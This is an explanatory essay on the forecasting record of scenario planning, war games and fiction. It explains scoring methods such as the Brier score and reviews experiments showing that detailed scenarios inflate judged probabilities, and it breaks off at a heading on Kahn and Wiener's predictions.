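# The track record of scenarios, war games and fiction in forecasting transformative technologies

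## What the narrative methods are and how their record can be judged

Scenarios, war games, role-play and fiction are ways of thinking about the future through stories. Armies, governments and companies use them to prepare for technologies that do not exist yet or have not yet spread. Over the past seventy years, the stories have covered nuclear weapons, computers, the internet, automation and artificial intelligence. The main alternative is the numerical forecast, which gives a quantity, date or probability that can be checked later. The two are difficult to compare because many scenario writers deny that they are predicting anything, and because old predictions, even sincere ones, are hard to grade.

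A scenario describes a course of events leading from the present to a possible future. The narrative methods differ in who makes up the events, how many versions there are, and how people use them. To illustrate, suppose a postal company in a hilly region has to decide in 2027 whether to deliver parcels by drone.

### How each method works

Scenario planning means writing several contrasting scenarios and testing a decision against each, usually without giving them probabilities. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-by-two matrix as the standard method in many fields. Officials who follow *The Futures Toolkit*, a UK government guide, begin by listing the forces that could shape their policy area and sorting them by importance and uncertainty. They look for at least ten that are both important and uncertain,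 and turn each into a line between two opposite outcomes. Then they pick two lines that do not depend on each other and cross them to form the matrix.

The postal company's planners might ask whether drones will become cheaper than vans and whether the rules on flying over homes will be loose or tight. Combining the answers gives four worlds, set perhaps ten years ahead. The planners write a short story about each, describing its work, shopping and politics, and give it a name that doesn't reveal which world they prefer. Then they ask how each option they are considering would fare in each world.

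| Option in 2027 | Cheap drones, loose rules | Cheap drones, tight rules | Costly drones, loose rules | Costly drones, tight rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build forty drone depots | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Try four depots, reserve land for more | Works, a little late | Works if moved to remote routes | Small loss | Small loss |
| Buy vans for ten years | Fails | Works | Works | Works |

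The trial never does badly, so the planners would probably recommend it. The vans work in three of the four worlds, but that count is meaningless without knowing how likely each world is. If the planners privately think that cheap drones and loose rules are 70% likely, they should expect the vans to fail.

Two axes are also a drastic simplification. Pierre Wack, the economist who made the method famous at the oil company Shell, described an early French exercise in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). His team crossed the supply of natural gas with the country's oil regime and got only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used nine yes-or-no factors for its scenarios of advanced AI, which allow 512 combinations. Its staff threw out the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about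 ten groups.

A single-path scenario drops the contrast and tells one dated story, giving the author's best guess at each step. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is an example. In a story for the postal company, the aviation regulator might allow flights beyond the pilot's sight in March 2028, and two suppliers might halve their prices during 2029. By 2031 drones would carry 30% of rural parcels, and in 2032 the regulator would ban flights in school hours after a drone fell on a playground. Anyone can check the dated steps against events, which is a large part of the method's appeal and most of its risk to the author.

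In a war game, people play opposing sides and make decisions whose results shape the next move. A tabletop exercise, in which the players talk through a developing situation, is the simple form. The company might seat four teams to represent itself, an online retailer with its own drones, the regulator and a residents' association. The company announces forty depots. The retailer cuts its delivery price, and the residents go to court over the noise. An umpire decides the results, and the teams move again. Because the ending isn't scripted, the company may learn of a reaction it had never considered. But the game could have gone differently, so a single run that matches later events is weak evidence that the game could predict them.

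Role-play forecasting means predicting a real decision by having people play the parties and seeing what they decide. Suppose the company and the regulator really are in dispute over night flights and must settle by June. A forecaster writes a page about each party, gives the pages to ten groups of volunteers, and has each group negotiate for an hour. If seven of the ten groups agree on a night ban, the forecaster predicts a ban and compares that prediction with the actual outcome in June.

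A fiction-based exercise uses stories commissioned or invented for the purpose to think through how a technology might be used. The company could pay a novelist for ten pages about a village pharmacist who gets insulin by drone during a flood, and whose neighbour shoots down the next delivery because it hovers over his garden. Nobody expects these exact events, but the story may lead the company's lawyers to notice that they don't know who pays for the lost insulin. The boundary with scenario planning is loose. *The Futures Toolkit*, for example, has officials illustrate a finished scenario with invented headlines or "A Day in the Life of" somebody who lives in it.

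### Where the methods came from

War games are the oldest of these methods; Prussian officers trained with them in the 1820s. The modern scenario came out of nuclear strategy. Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's research arm, in 1947, and according to strategy+business he was soon telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The corporate planners Ian Wilson of General Electric and Wack of Shell came to him to find out whether scenarios would work for business.

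The meaning of "scenario" shifted as the method spread. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes Kahn's scenarios as sequences of events, much like a film synopsis, whereas Wilson and Wack wrote about alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led there. Wilson assigned probabilities to his four futures for the American consumer market but later gave up the practice, and Wack never used probabilities. Harvard Business Review (2013) reports that Ted Newland and Henk Alkema had sent the first oil-price scenarios to Shell's senior executives by mid-1971, though Wack usually gets the credit for Shell's work. Peter Schwartz, who had learned the method at the research institute SRI International and then at Shell, founded the consultancy Global Business Network with associates in the late 1980s. His book *The Art of the Long View* became the standard text,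 and the Shell style, without probabilities, spread with it.

The single-path scenario returns to Kahn's meaning of "scenario", a chain of events, but its author also presents each event as a best guess, which Kahn refused to do.

### Accuracy and usefulness

A reader can judge a story about the future by its accuracy (whether the events happened) or by its usefulness (whether it helped the people who worked with it make better decisions). Scenario planners mostly want their work judged by its usefulness. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a way to deal with uncertainty "without trying to predict the future".

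Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they were reasonably accurate more often than not. He argued that forecasters assume tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail at major shifts, just when a company most needs them. His team at Shell at first tried to write scenarios that would not embarrass them when they later compared them with reality. They then found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios, and changed their goal to altering how managers saw the world. Millett collects further arguments from the same school against assigning probabilities to scenarios. These hold that a probability makes a plausible story look like a prediction and tempts managers to prepare only for the most likely one, and that teams can agree a story is plausible even when they could never agree on its odds.

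A warning can be useful even if its prediction turns out false, because it may lead people to prevent the event it describes. Accuracy and usefulness may also have differed at Shell. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, think the scenarios that followed the company's famous oil-price scenarios were perhaps less farsighted but had far deeper impact, because senior leaders took ownership of them.

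Accuracy still matters, because testing a plan against four scenarios helps only if the real future turns out to resemble at least one of them. People also still judge the odds when planners leave them unstated. Millett, drawing on more than a hundred projects, reports that teams and executives drift towards the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether "plausible", the word planners favour, leads people to consider more extreme outcomes than "probable" does. They asked people for extreme outcomes of the pandemic or of the British housing market, and the two words drew much the same values. Only asking for "surprising" outcomes drew more extreme ones.

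Planners who refuse to predict can also claim success too easily. The scenarios in a two-by-two matrix describe opposite outcomes, so whatever happens will look somewhat like one of them. Planners may also choose scenarios for reasons unrelated to likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely downloadable but not misused on a large scale. Its staff explained that they did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the benign case was unlikely. That is sensible for a planning exercise, but it means the share of scenarios that end badly doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

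### Scoring a forecast

With numerical forecasts there is an agreed tool, the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out to find a score that would not push forecasters into saying something other than what they thought. His formula is

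P = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, fᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gives to outcome j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the regulator will permit night flights by 2030, and so a 10% chance that it won't. If the regulator permits them, the Brier score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 2, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.5. Many later writers count only one side of the question, which halves all these figures, so a Brier score of 0.2 is good in the two-sided form but mediocre in the one-sided form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* proposes a scale on which perfect foresight earns 100% and always answering 50% earns 50%.

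Under this rule, overstating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by stating 70%, but 0.60 by stating 100% to sound decisive.

A score also needs a comparison, and the natural one is the base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases. In Brier's example it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, which is better than the 0.42 that someone with no skill would have scored by answering 30% every time. With technology, it is hard to decide which past cases are similar. Delivery drones could be compared with helicopters, which stayed rare, or with vans, which became common.

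Forecasts are well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier also checked this, on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster had given 80% or more, it rained half the time. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster valuable, since anyone who always repeats the base rate will have it.

Forecasters get their numbers in several ways. Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend, such as the price of batteries. A Delphi survey questions experts anonymously over several rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. Tournaments that score thousands of forecasts have also identified superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were among the most accurate.

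Single-path scenarios seldom include a probability for each step, so they have to be judged another way. One measure is the pace multiplier, which is real progress divided by the progress the scenario described for the same period. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule. If the drone story has the share of rural parcels delivered by drone rising from zero to 30% by 2031, and the actual share that year is 15%, the multiplier is 0.5.

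### Why a detailed story is an unlikely one

The conjunction rule holds that a chain of events can never be more probable than any one event in it. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on. A story of ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, therefore has about an 11% chance of happening in full (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If each step is 90% likely, the chance is about 35%. For an even chance, each step has to be about 93% likely.

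Experiments have found that detail makes a story feel more convincing, but an added detail can never make it more probable. Wack applied this at Shell. The company's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves that forecast demand required, but only a very small chance that all of them would. He called the scenario in which everything went well "three-miracles" because it required that outcome and two other strokes of luck.

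Single-path scenarios can still be useful under this rule. Suppose that each of the ten steps has one alternative, and that the 80% holds whatever came before. Any one story that differs from the author's at exactly one step then has a probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 2.7%. The author's version is four times as likely as any of these, yet it is still wrong somewhere about 89% of the time. On average it holds for between three and four steps before the first miss. We therefore learn little from the fact that such a story did not come true. It is fairer to judge it by how far it held, which steps failed, and whether events moved faster or slower than it described.

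### How grading goes wrong

Most old predictions are written in prose without probabilities, so someone has to judge whether each one came true. In his Open Philanthropy study *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. The first obstacle he lists is vague wording. One of his examples is a 1975 forecast that by 2000 a satellite relay system would carry data "at gigabit rates". It is unclear whether one gigabit per second is enough, and whether the system must sustain that rate or only reach it at its peak. Even so, this is fairly precise for a long-range forecast, whereas "drones will be common by 2031" is too vague to judge.

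Graders usually also know the outcome, which affects how they interpret a prediction. Someone with a smartphone will read an old line about a pocket device that keeps families in touch as describing a phone, while a reader at the time might have pictured a pager. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. One way to reduce it is to have one person write down what the prediction means, and what would count against it, before a second person looks up what happened.

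The same problem is worse when authors grade themselves, because they remember what they meant. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that tracks its staff's forecasts, lists among the weaknesses of its data that the person who made a prediction typically scores it and that the scored predictions are not a random sample.

Remembering only the hits is probably the most damaging error, because it happens before any grading starts. If a thousand writers each make a guess with a 1% chance of being right, about ten will be right, and people will quote those ten. In the comments on *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier post by Muehlhauser, one reader brought up Murray Leinster's 1946 story about networked home computers. Another replied that pulp magazines printed so many different stories that one could find a plausible match for almost any invention. The remedy is to list every prediction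 in a book, or every scenario in a set, and grade them all. Even then, the list will omit whatever its author never thought of, so a futurist can do well on every stated prediction and still miss the web.

### Four questions to ask of every record

An overall percentage of hits can still mislead, because it combines predictions about what a technology will do, when it will do it, how widely people will use it, and what will follow from its use. For the postal company, these might be predictions about whether a drone can carry five kilos over a ridge in the rain, whether it can do so by 2029, whether a third of rural parcels will travel that way, and whether village shops will then close.

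Forecasters may do well on one kind of question and badly on another. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impressions after tracking down many old predictions. He thought futurists had judged what would become feasible far better than educated opinion of their day, but had often expected it too early. In his view they had also shown little ability, like everyone else, to foresee which feasible products people would want or what the long-run social consequences would be. These are impressions, and he wished for a systematic survey, so they are hypotheses to test against the scored records.

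The distinction affects scoring. In the list of a hundred innovations that Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected by the year 2000, for example, one entry may require only a working device, while the next may require widespread use. A grader who treats these as the same kind of claim can change the total score substantially. Consequences are the hardest to grade because they seldom have one cause. A village shop, for instance, can close for reasons unrelated to drones.

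## Experiments on what scenarios do to judgment

Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable, yet people often rate the detailed version as more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this among professional forecasters as well as students. In July 1982, at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul, they asked 115 people questions about the coming year. Most were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their jobs.

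### A story against the bare event inside it

Some of the forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations, also in 1983. By the conjunction rule, the second probability can't be higher than the first. But the forecasters who read about Poland gave an average answer of 0.47%, against 0.14% from those who read only about the suspension. (Both are geometric means, in which a few very high guesses count for less than in an ordinary average.)

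A question about oil gave the same result. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. The researchers guessed that the gap was smaller here because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. They also tested 245 students at the University of British Columbia. Half put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people at 2.2%. The other half put the chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood at 3.1%.

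These figures are rough because participants chose from nine categories ranging from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more". Both groups in Istanbul thought a break in relations very unlikely, and none took place. The experiment therefore showed that the forecasters' estimates were inconsistent, but not that either group forecast badly.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that an invasion of Poland makes a break in relations seem more likely because people find it easier to judge how probable an effect is once its cause has happened than how probable it is that both happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break in relations half the time. The chance of both is 0.5%, but the 50% comes to mind more easily and raises the forecaster's estimate.

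The researchers tested the role of the causal link between age and heart attacks with a question about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Students judged which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Among those without statistical training, 58% wrongly chose the second. When the second option was changed to Mr F. having had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr G., being over 55, the error rate fell to 29%.

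In another problem, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a man with a smuggling conviction by how likely they were. When one option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, half the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option mentioned the killing without a motive, only 23% did. From several problems like this one, the researchers concluded that adding a motive raises an event's judged probability when the motive explains the event well, is fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. Scenario writers look for causes that meet these conditions.

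Each participant in Istanbul saw only one version of a question. Readers of a published scenario are in the same position, because they see the story without the bare outcome beside it. Statistical training seems to help little in this situation. In the best-known problem from the same research, people read a sketch of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice as a student. They then judged how probable it was that she was a bank teller, or that she was both a bank teller and an active feminist. Doctoral students in decision science who saw only one of the two statements answered much as beginners did. They did better than beginners only in the versions that showed the statements together and made the logic most obvious.

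In the Istanbul experiment, the story may have corrected an oversight, as scenario planners hope their stories will. Poland was under martial law in July 1982, and forecasters who saw only the question about diplomatic relations may have forgotten this and guessed too low. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the inconsistency could come from overrating the story, underrating the event on its own, or both. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on a probability, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of arriving at that probability.

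Their second reason for this objection concerns plans. A plan with ten steps that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, will probably fail. But a story of success is easier to believe, because each of its steps sounds likely, while each of the many ways the plan could fail sounds unlikely.

The researchers designed their problems to provoke errors, and they warned that the results don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary life. The errors also depend heavily on wording. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of untrained students gave a higher figure for the second question. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, the error rate dropped to 25%, and it dropped to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A scenario team could likewise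 ask in how many of 100 possible futures the whole story happens, though the researchers tested this wording on facts about a survey, not on forecasts.

### Imagining and explaining

Scenario planners usually ask people to write a scenario or spend a day working through one, rather than just read it. Carroll (1978) tested a small version of this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated Carter's chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. Carter won, so the first group's ratings were closer to the outcome, but only because Carroll had assigned them the winning candidate.

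In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the championship the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record. Scenario exercises often feed into numerical plans, so it would be useful to know whether imagining an outcome generally changes forecasts of single memorable events but not of numbers. One experiment with 93 students is thin evidence for that.

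Carroll also asked some students in each experiment to explain the event they had imagined. Their answers were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. He took this as a sign that events seem likelier when they come to mind easily, whether or not the person has worked out a cause.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed these experiments and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He offered a different account of why, arguing that to explain how something could happen, a person has to assume for a while that it does, and then ask how well the evidence fits. During that time the person frames the problem around the possibility, weighs the evidence in its light, looks for information that bears on it and pays less attention to the alternatives. In his view, any task that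 makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. Writing a scenario or spending a workshop in one is such a task. Decades later, Tešić and Hahn still describe the effect of explanations on confidence as a consistent finding.

Hirt and Markman call the effect the explanation bias, and they studied an obvious remedy, having people explain several outcomes instead of one. Scenario planners independently adopted the same remedy by writing contrasting stories. If each story makes its own ending seem more likely by a similar amount, the effects might cancel out. Whether they do depends on whether people remember that the probabilities must add up to a fixed total.

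### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people do not remember. He collected and scored political experts' predictions over about twenty years, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported the results of taking some of them through scenario exercises on the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. He borrowed the technique from consultants, who ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would and to write full stories about how each one could happen.

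Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. After it, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to the economist Bryan Caplan (2006), in *Mind Wide Open*. Each future had become more believable as the experts filled in the details. For example, Quebec might leave, after which the Maritime provinces might stay close to Ontario while Alberta moved closer to the United States. Tetlock explained that the vivid images and plausible plots make it hard for people to keep the other possibilities in mind.

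This result bears on the more favorable interpretation of the Istanbul experiment. If people only underrate outcomes they haven't thought about, a scenario exercise should raise some probabilities and lower others. Correcting oversights alone can't produce a total of 158%, because the probabilities should sum to 100%. On average, the experts must have overrated the outcomes they were considering.

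This error worsens a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose the postal company's planners spend a day on their four drone scenarios and then give each a 40% chance, for a total of 160%. Whichever scenario happens, their score is 0.6² + 3 × 0.4² = 0.84. If they had given each 25%, it would have been 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. In general, for any set of probabilities that adds up to the wrong total, there is a set adding up to 100% that scores better whatever happens.

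Scenario exercises harmed some experts' judgment more than others'. Tetlock placed experts on a scale between two types, named after the animals in an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain the world through one big idea and defend it, while foxes draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs in the rest of his research but worse in the scenario exercises, and foxes judging their own specialty did worst of all. Hedgehogs did better in these exercises because they dismissed odd hypotheticals.

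According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, imagining a scenario raised its judged probability more for experts than for dilettantes, Tetlock's word for educated people judging outside their field. The effect was larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. When Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities didn't add up to 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to the figures they had given before the exercise, while foxes tended to keep the relative weights they had reached during it.

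The finding about change is the most worrying one for forecasting, because Tetlock's experts already overestimated the probability of change from the status quo, and the scenario exercise increased that error. If the same thing happens with technology, scenario exercises would worsen the tendency Muehlhauser thought he saw in futurists to expect feasible developments too early.

The evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate is weaker than the evidence that they made probabilities add up to more than 100%. Caplan reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen, and LeCompte describes the evidence of reduced accuracy as limited. Canada is still one country, but in 1995 Quebec's voters came within about a percentage point of choosing independence. A judgment about accuracy based on two countries depends a good deal on this sort of luck,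 whereas probabilities totaling 158% would have been wrong whatever Quebec decided.

Tetlock did find one benefit of scenarios, a reduction in hindsight bias. Experts who thought back over the conditions of a past period remembered their own old forecasts more accurately. But when he asked them to imagine alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%, and the foxes again made this error most.

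### Forty-five minutes of scenario training

A few years later Tetlock helped run a much larger test, in which scenario thinking did rather better. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which sponsors research for the American intelligence agencies, had set up a forecasting tournament between five university groups. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, built experiments into its entry. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the results of the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

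In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, 1,593 volunteers gave probabilities directly, and the researchers randomly assigned them to nine conditions. (Another 653 people traded in prediction markets, which the researchers analysed separately.) Three conditions gave no training, three gave scenario training and three gave probability training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes at the start of the year. The conditions also differed in whether forecasters worked alone, worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, or worked in teams of up to 25 who could argue and share news on a website.

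The scenario module taught forecasters to generate new futures, take more possibilities seriously and lay them out in decision trees. Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that they practised identifying drivers and considering the best and worst cases. The probability module taught them to look for similar past cases, average the estimates of several models, polls or expert panels, and extend trends for quantities that change continuously. It also covered overconfidence, neglect of base rates and the tendency to look for confirming evidence.

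The participants then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012, and could update their probabilities until a question closed. Their scores covered the 85 questions that closed that year. Participants with scenario training scored better than those with no training, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials if the training had no effect. Participants with probability training scored better than those with scenario training, by a gap that would occur by chance between two and three times in a hundred.

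Mellers and colleagues also report average Brier scores for forecasts made at different points while a question was open, using only questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% on a two-outcome question scores 0.5.

| How forecasters worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
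| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

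Scenario training helped mainly at the start. Averaged over the three ways of working, it improved the score by 0.04 in the first week and by less than 0.01 after that. In teams, people with scenario training did slightly worse in the last week than people with no training. Probability training improved the score by about 0.06 in the first week and kept an advantage of about 0.04 to the end. These are small differences between raw averages, and people chose which questions to answer, so the pattern is only suggestive. (For their main tests, the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each question.)

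The pattern can be read in favour of scenarios or against them. In the first week a forecaster has little news to go on, so it helps to have thought of several ways the question might turn out. Someone forecasting technology twenty years ahead is always in that position. But probability training helped more, even in the first week.

A scenario exercise worsened the judgment of Tetlock's experts, but scenario training later improved that of his volunteers. The content of the training module probably explains much of the difference. It warned against overpredicting change and against assigning probabilities that total more than 100% to outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the same errors the experts had made over Canada. Because the module combined scenario thinking with these warnings, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from each.

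Other features of the design limit the conclusion. No group received 45 minutes of unrelated instruction, so some of the benefit of both modules may have come from the attention that any course brings. The volunteers were mostly American men, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers did not test the scenario module again, because they carried forward only the most effective approaches from the first year. They randomly reassigned its participants to either probability training or the untrained group. Probability training still beat no training in the second year, even though some of the untrained group had taken the scenario module.

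The tournament's largest limit as evidence about long-range scenarios is the kind of question it used. Over the two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for longer than 418. They concerned elections, wars, treaties and economic shifts. Such events often have a usable base rate, and forecasters learned their scores within months. Somebody forecasting a new technology decades ahead has neither advantage, and it is unclear whether probability training would keep its lead without them. The organisers also supplied the questions, so the experiment did not measure how well scenarios help people discover which questions to ask, which scenario planners say is where their method is most useful.

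One of the questions shows what base rates can miss. In September 2011 the organisers asked whether a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered it as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, on a scale where 2 is the worst possible score, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31. The case fits Wack's complaint about forecasts, but the trained forecasters did better than the untrained ones over the whole set of questions.

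### Scenarios and confidence

The tournament tested whether training made people more accurate. Most experiments by management researchers have measured confidence instead, because scenario planners often present their method as a cure for executives' overconfidence. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managerial judgment, all of which used students.

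Two experiments found that scenarios had opposite effects on confidence. Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students choose a strategic issue and forecast related quantities, such as a profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, the students became less confident and widened their ranges. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population fifty years ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios expressed more confidence in their forecasts than a control group that read none. In a third experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that using scenarios made students less sensitive to how a problem was framed, and that the students rated their own decisions as better, though such self-ratings are weak evidence of decision quality.

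Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement over confidence. Schoemaker had no control group, so something other than the scenarios may have widened the ranges. His students also knew more about their subject than the undergraduates did about theirs. The second reason fits Koehler's account of explanation. An undergraduate who has never thought about Chicago's murder rate fifty years from now gets reasons from a scenario, and having reasons raises confidence. An MBA student who already has a view about a profit margin is more likely to find reasons against it in a scenario. This explanation is a guess, since neither experiment deliberately varied the students' knowledge.

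The measures also differ. A student could widen a range and still feel surer about a single figure, so the two are not exact opposites. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident.

### Freight planners and their investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied how scenarios affected practitioners' judgment in three workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing roads, railways and port facilities for the next thirty years. The agencies picked participants for their knowledge of the region, typically owners of haulage companies, transport executives at large firms and government planners. The researchers had written four scenarios for the project using the standard method of crossing two uncertainties.

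The experts first answered a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned them to scenarios at random, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. The experts read a brochure on their scenario at home before each group met to watch a video set in that scenario and discuss what the region would need in it. Each member then used poker chips to divide a hundred points among the investments, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and filled in the questionnaire again. After lunch the groups came together, watched the videos for all the scenarios, compared their votes and answered the questionnaire a third time.

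In the first workshop, at a state transport department, the experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of 343 judgments between the first questionnaire and the last. In the second, at a seaport, they did so in 69% of 285. Yet overall confidence barely changed. At the port, where the researchers could calculate an average, it was 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

Individual judgments moved in both directions, which the average obscured. After the experts at the port had worked with a single scenario, 47% of all changed judgments had become more favourable to the investment and 53% less favourable. When a group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of its members' changed judgments had become more favourable. When a group had voted an investment wasteful, 69% had become less favourable. Judgments of investments voted neither useful nor wasteful became more favourable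 about as often as the average. Results at the state transport department were similar.

This is another reason the student experiments could disagree. If a scenario moves people towards whatever does well in it, their confidence will rise when the scenario agrees with what they already thought and fall when it doesn't. The average result then depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote and who received them.

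It also means that the choice of scenario influences the advice. Experts were randomly assigned a scenario to read, and their views then tended to move with it. Someone who commissions a single vivid scenario and has experts spend a morning on it can expect them to become somewhat keener on whatever it favours. This is a particular problem for single-path scenarios, because their readers don't see the alternatives, whereas these experts watched videos of the other three scenarios after lunch.

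After one scenario, the port experts changed 37% of the judgments they had started out completely certain about, compared with 71% of all judgments. Part of the gap is an artefact of the scale, since someone who is already completely certain can't become any surer. But people who are certain may also discount a story that contradicts them. If so, scenarios have the least effect on the people whose overconfidence they are supposed to reduce.

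These results call for some caution. The agencies were using the workshops for real planning, so there was no control group, and it is impossible to say how many of the changes came from the scenarios rather than from a day of discussion or from answering the same questions again. The groups whose opinions the researchers tracked also voted on which investments counted as useful, so some agreement between their votes and their opinions is unsurprising. The experts were not accountable for their recommendations, and they used the scenarios only once, whereas a company like Shell uses them continually.

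The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, tested whether working with scenarios led experts to choose more flexible investments, which scenario planners care about more than confidence. The 27 experts chose one of four investment strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings, ports and highway corridors. The strategies ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money for that kind of infrastructure, the most flexible. The experts chose specific projects in 65% of cases before the workshop and in 50% after working with several scenarios. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. Support for the most flexible rose from 7% to 11%, which could be due to chance.

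The statistical tests treat the 351 pairs of answers as independent, but they came from 27 people who had spent the day together, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible strategies, which may have led some experts to favour them. Still, this is the effect that the method's supporters predict, and the postal company's planners would probably recognise it, since they preferred testing four depots to committing to forty. Nobody yet knows whether the more flexible choices were better, because the thirty-year period the experts were planning for has more than a decade left.

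## Futurists' predictions scored against events

The freight planners' choices can't be graded yet, but Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's predictions can, because they covered the years up to 2000. In *The Next Thirty-Three Years*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) listed a hundred areas in which technological innovation would "almost certainly" occur by 2000. The list also appeared in their book *The Year 2000*. Several people have since graded every entry, so their assessments include the misses as well as the hits.

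### The Hudson Institute's hundred innovations

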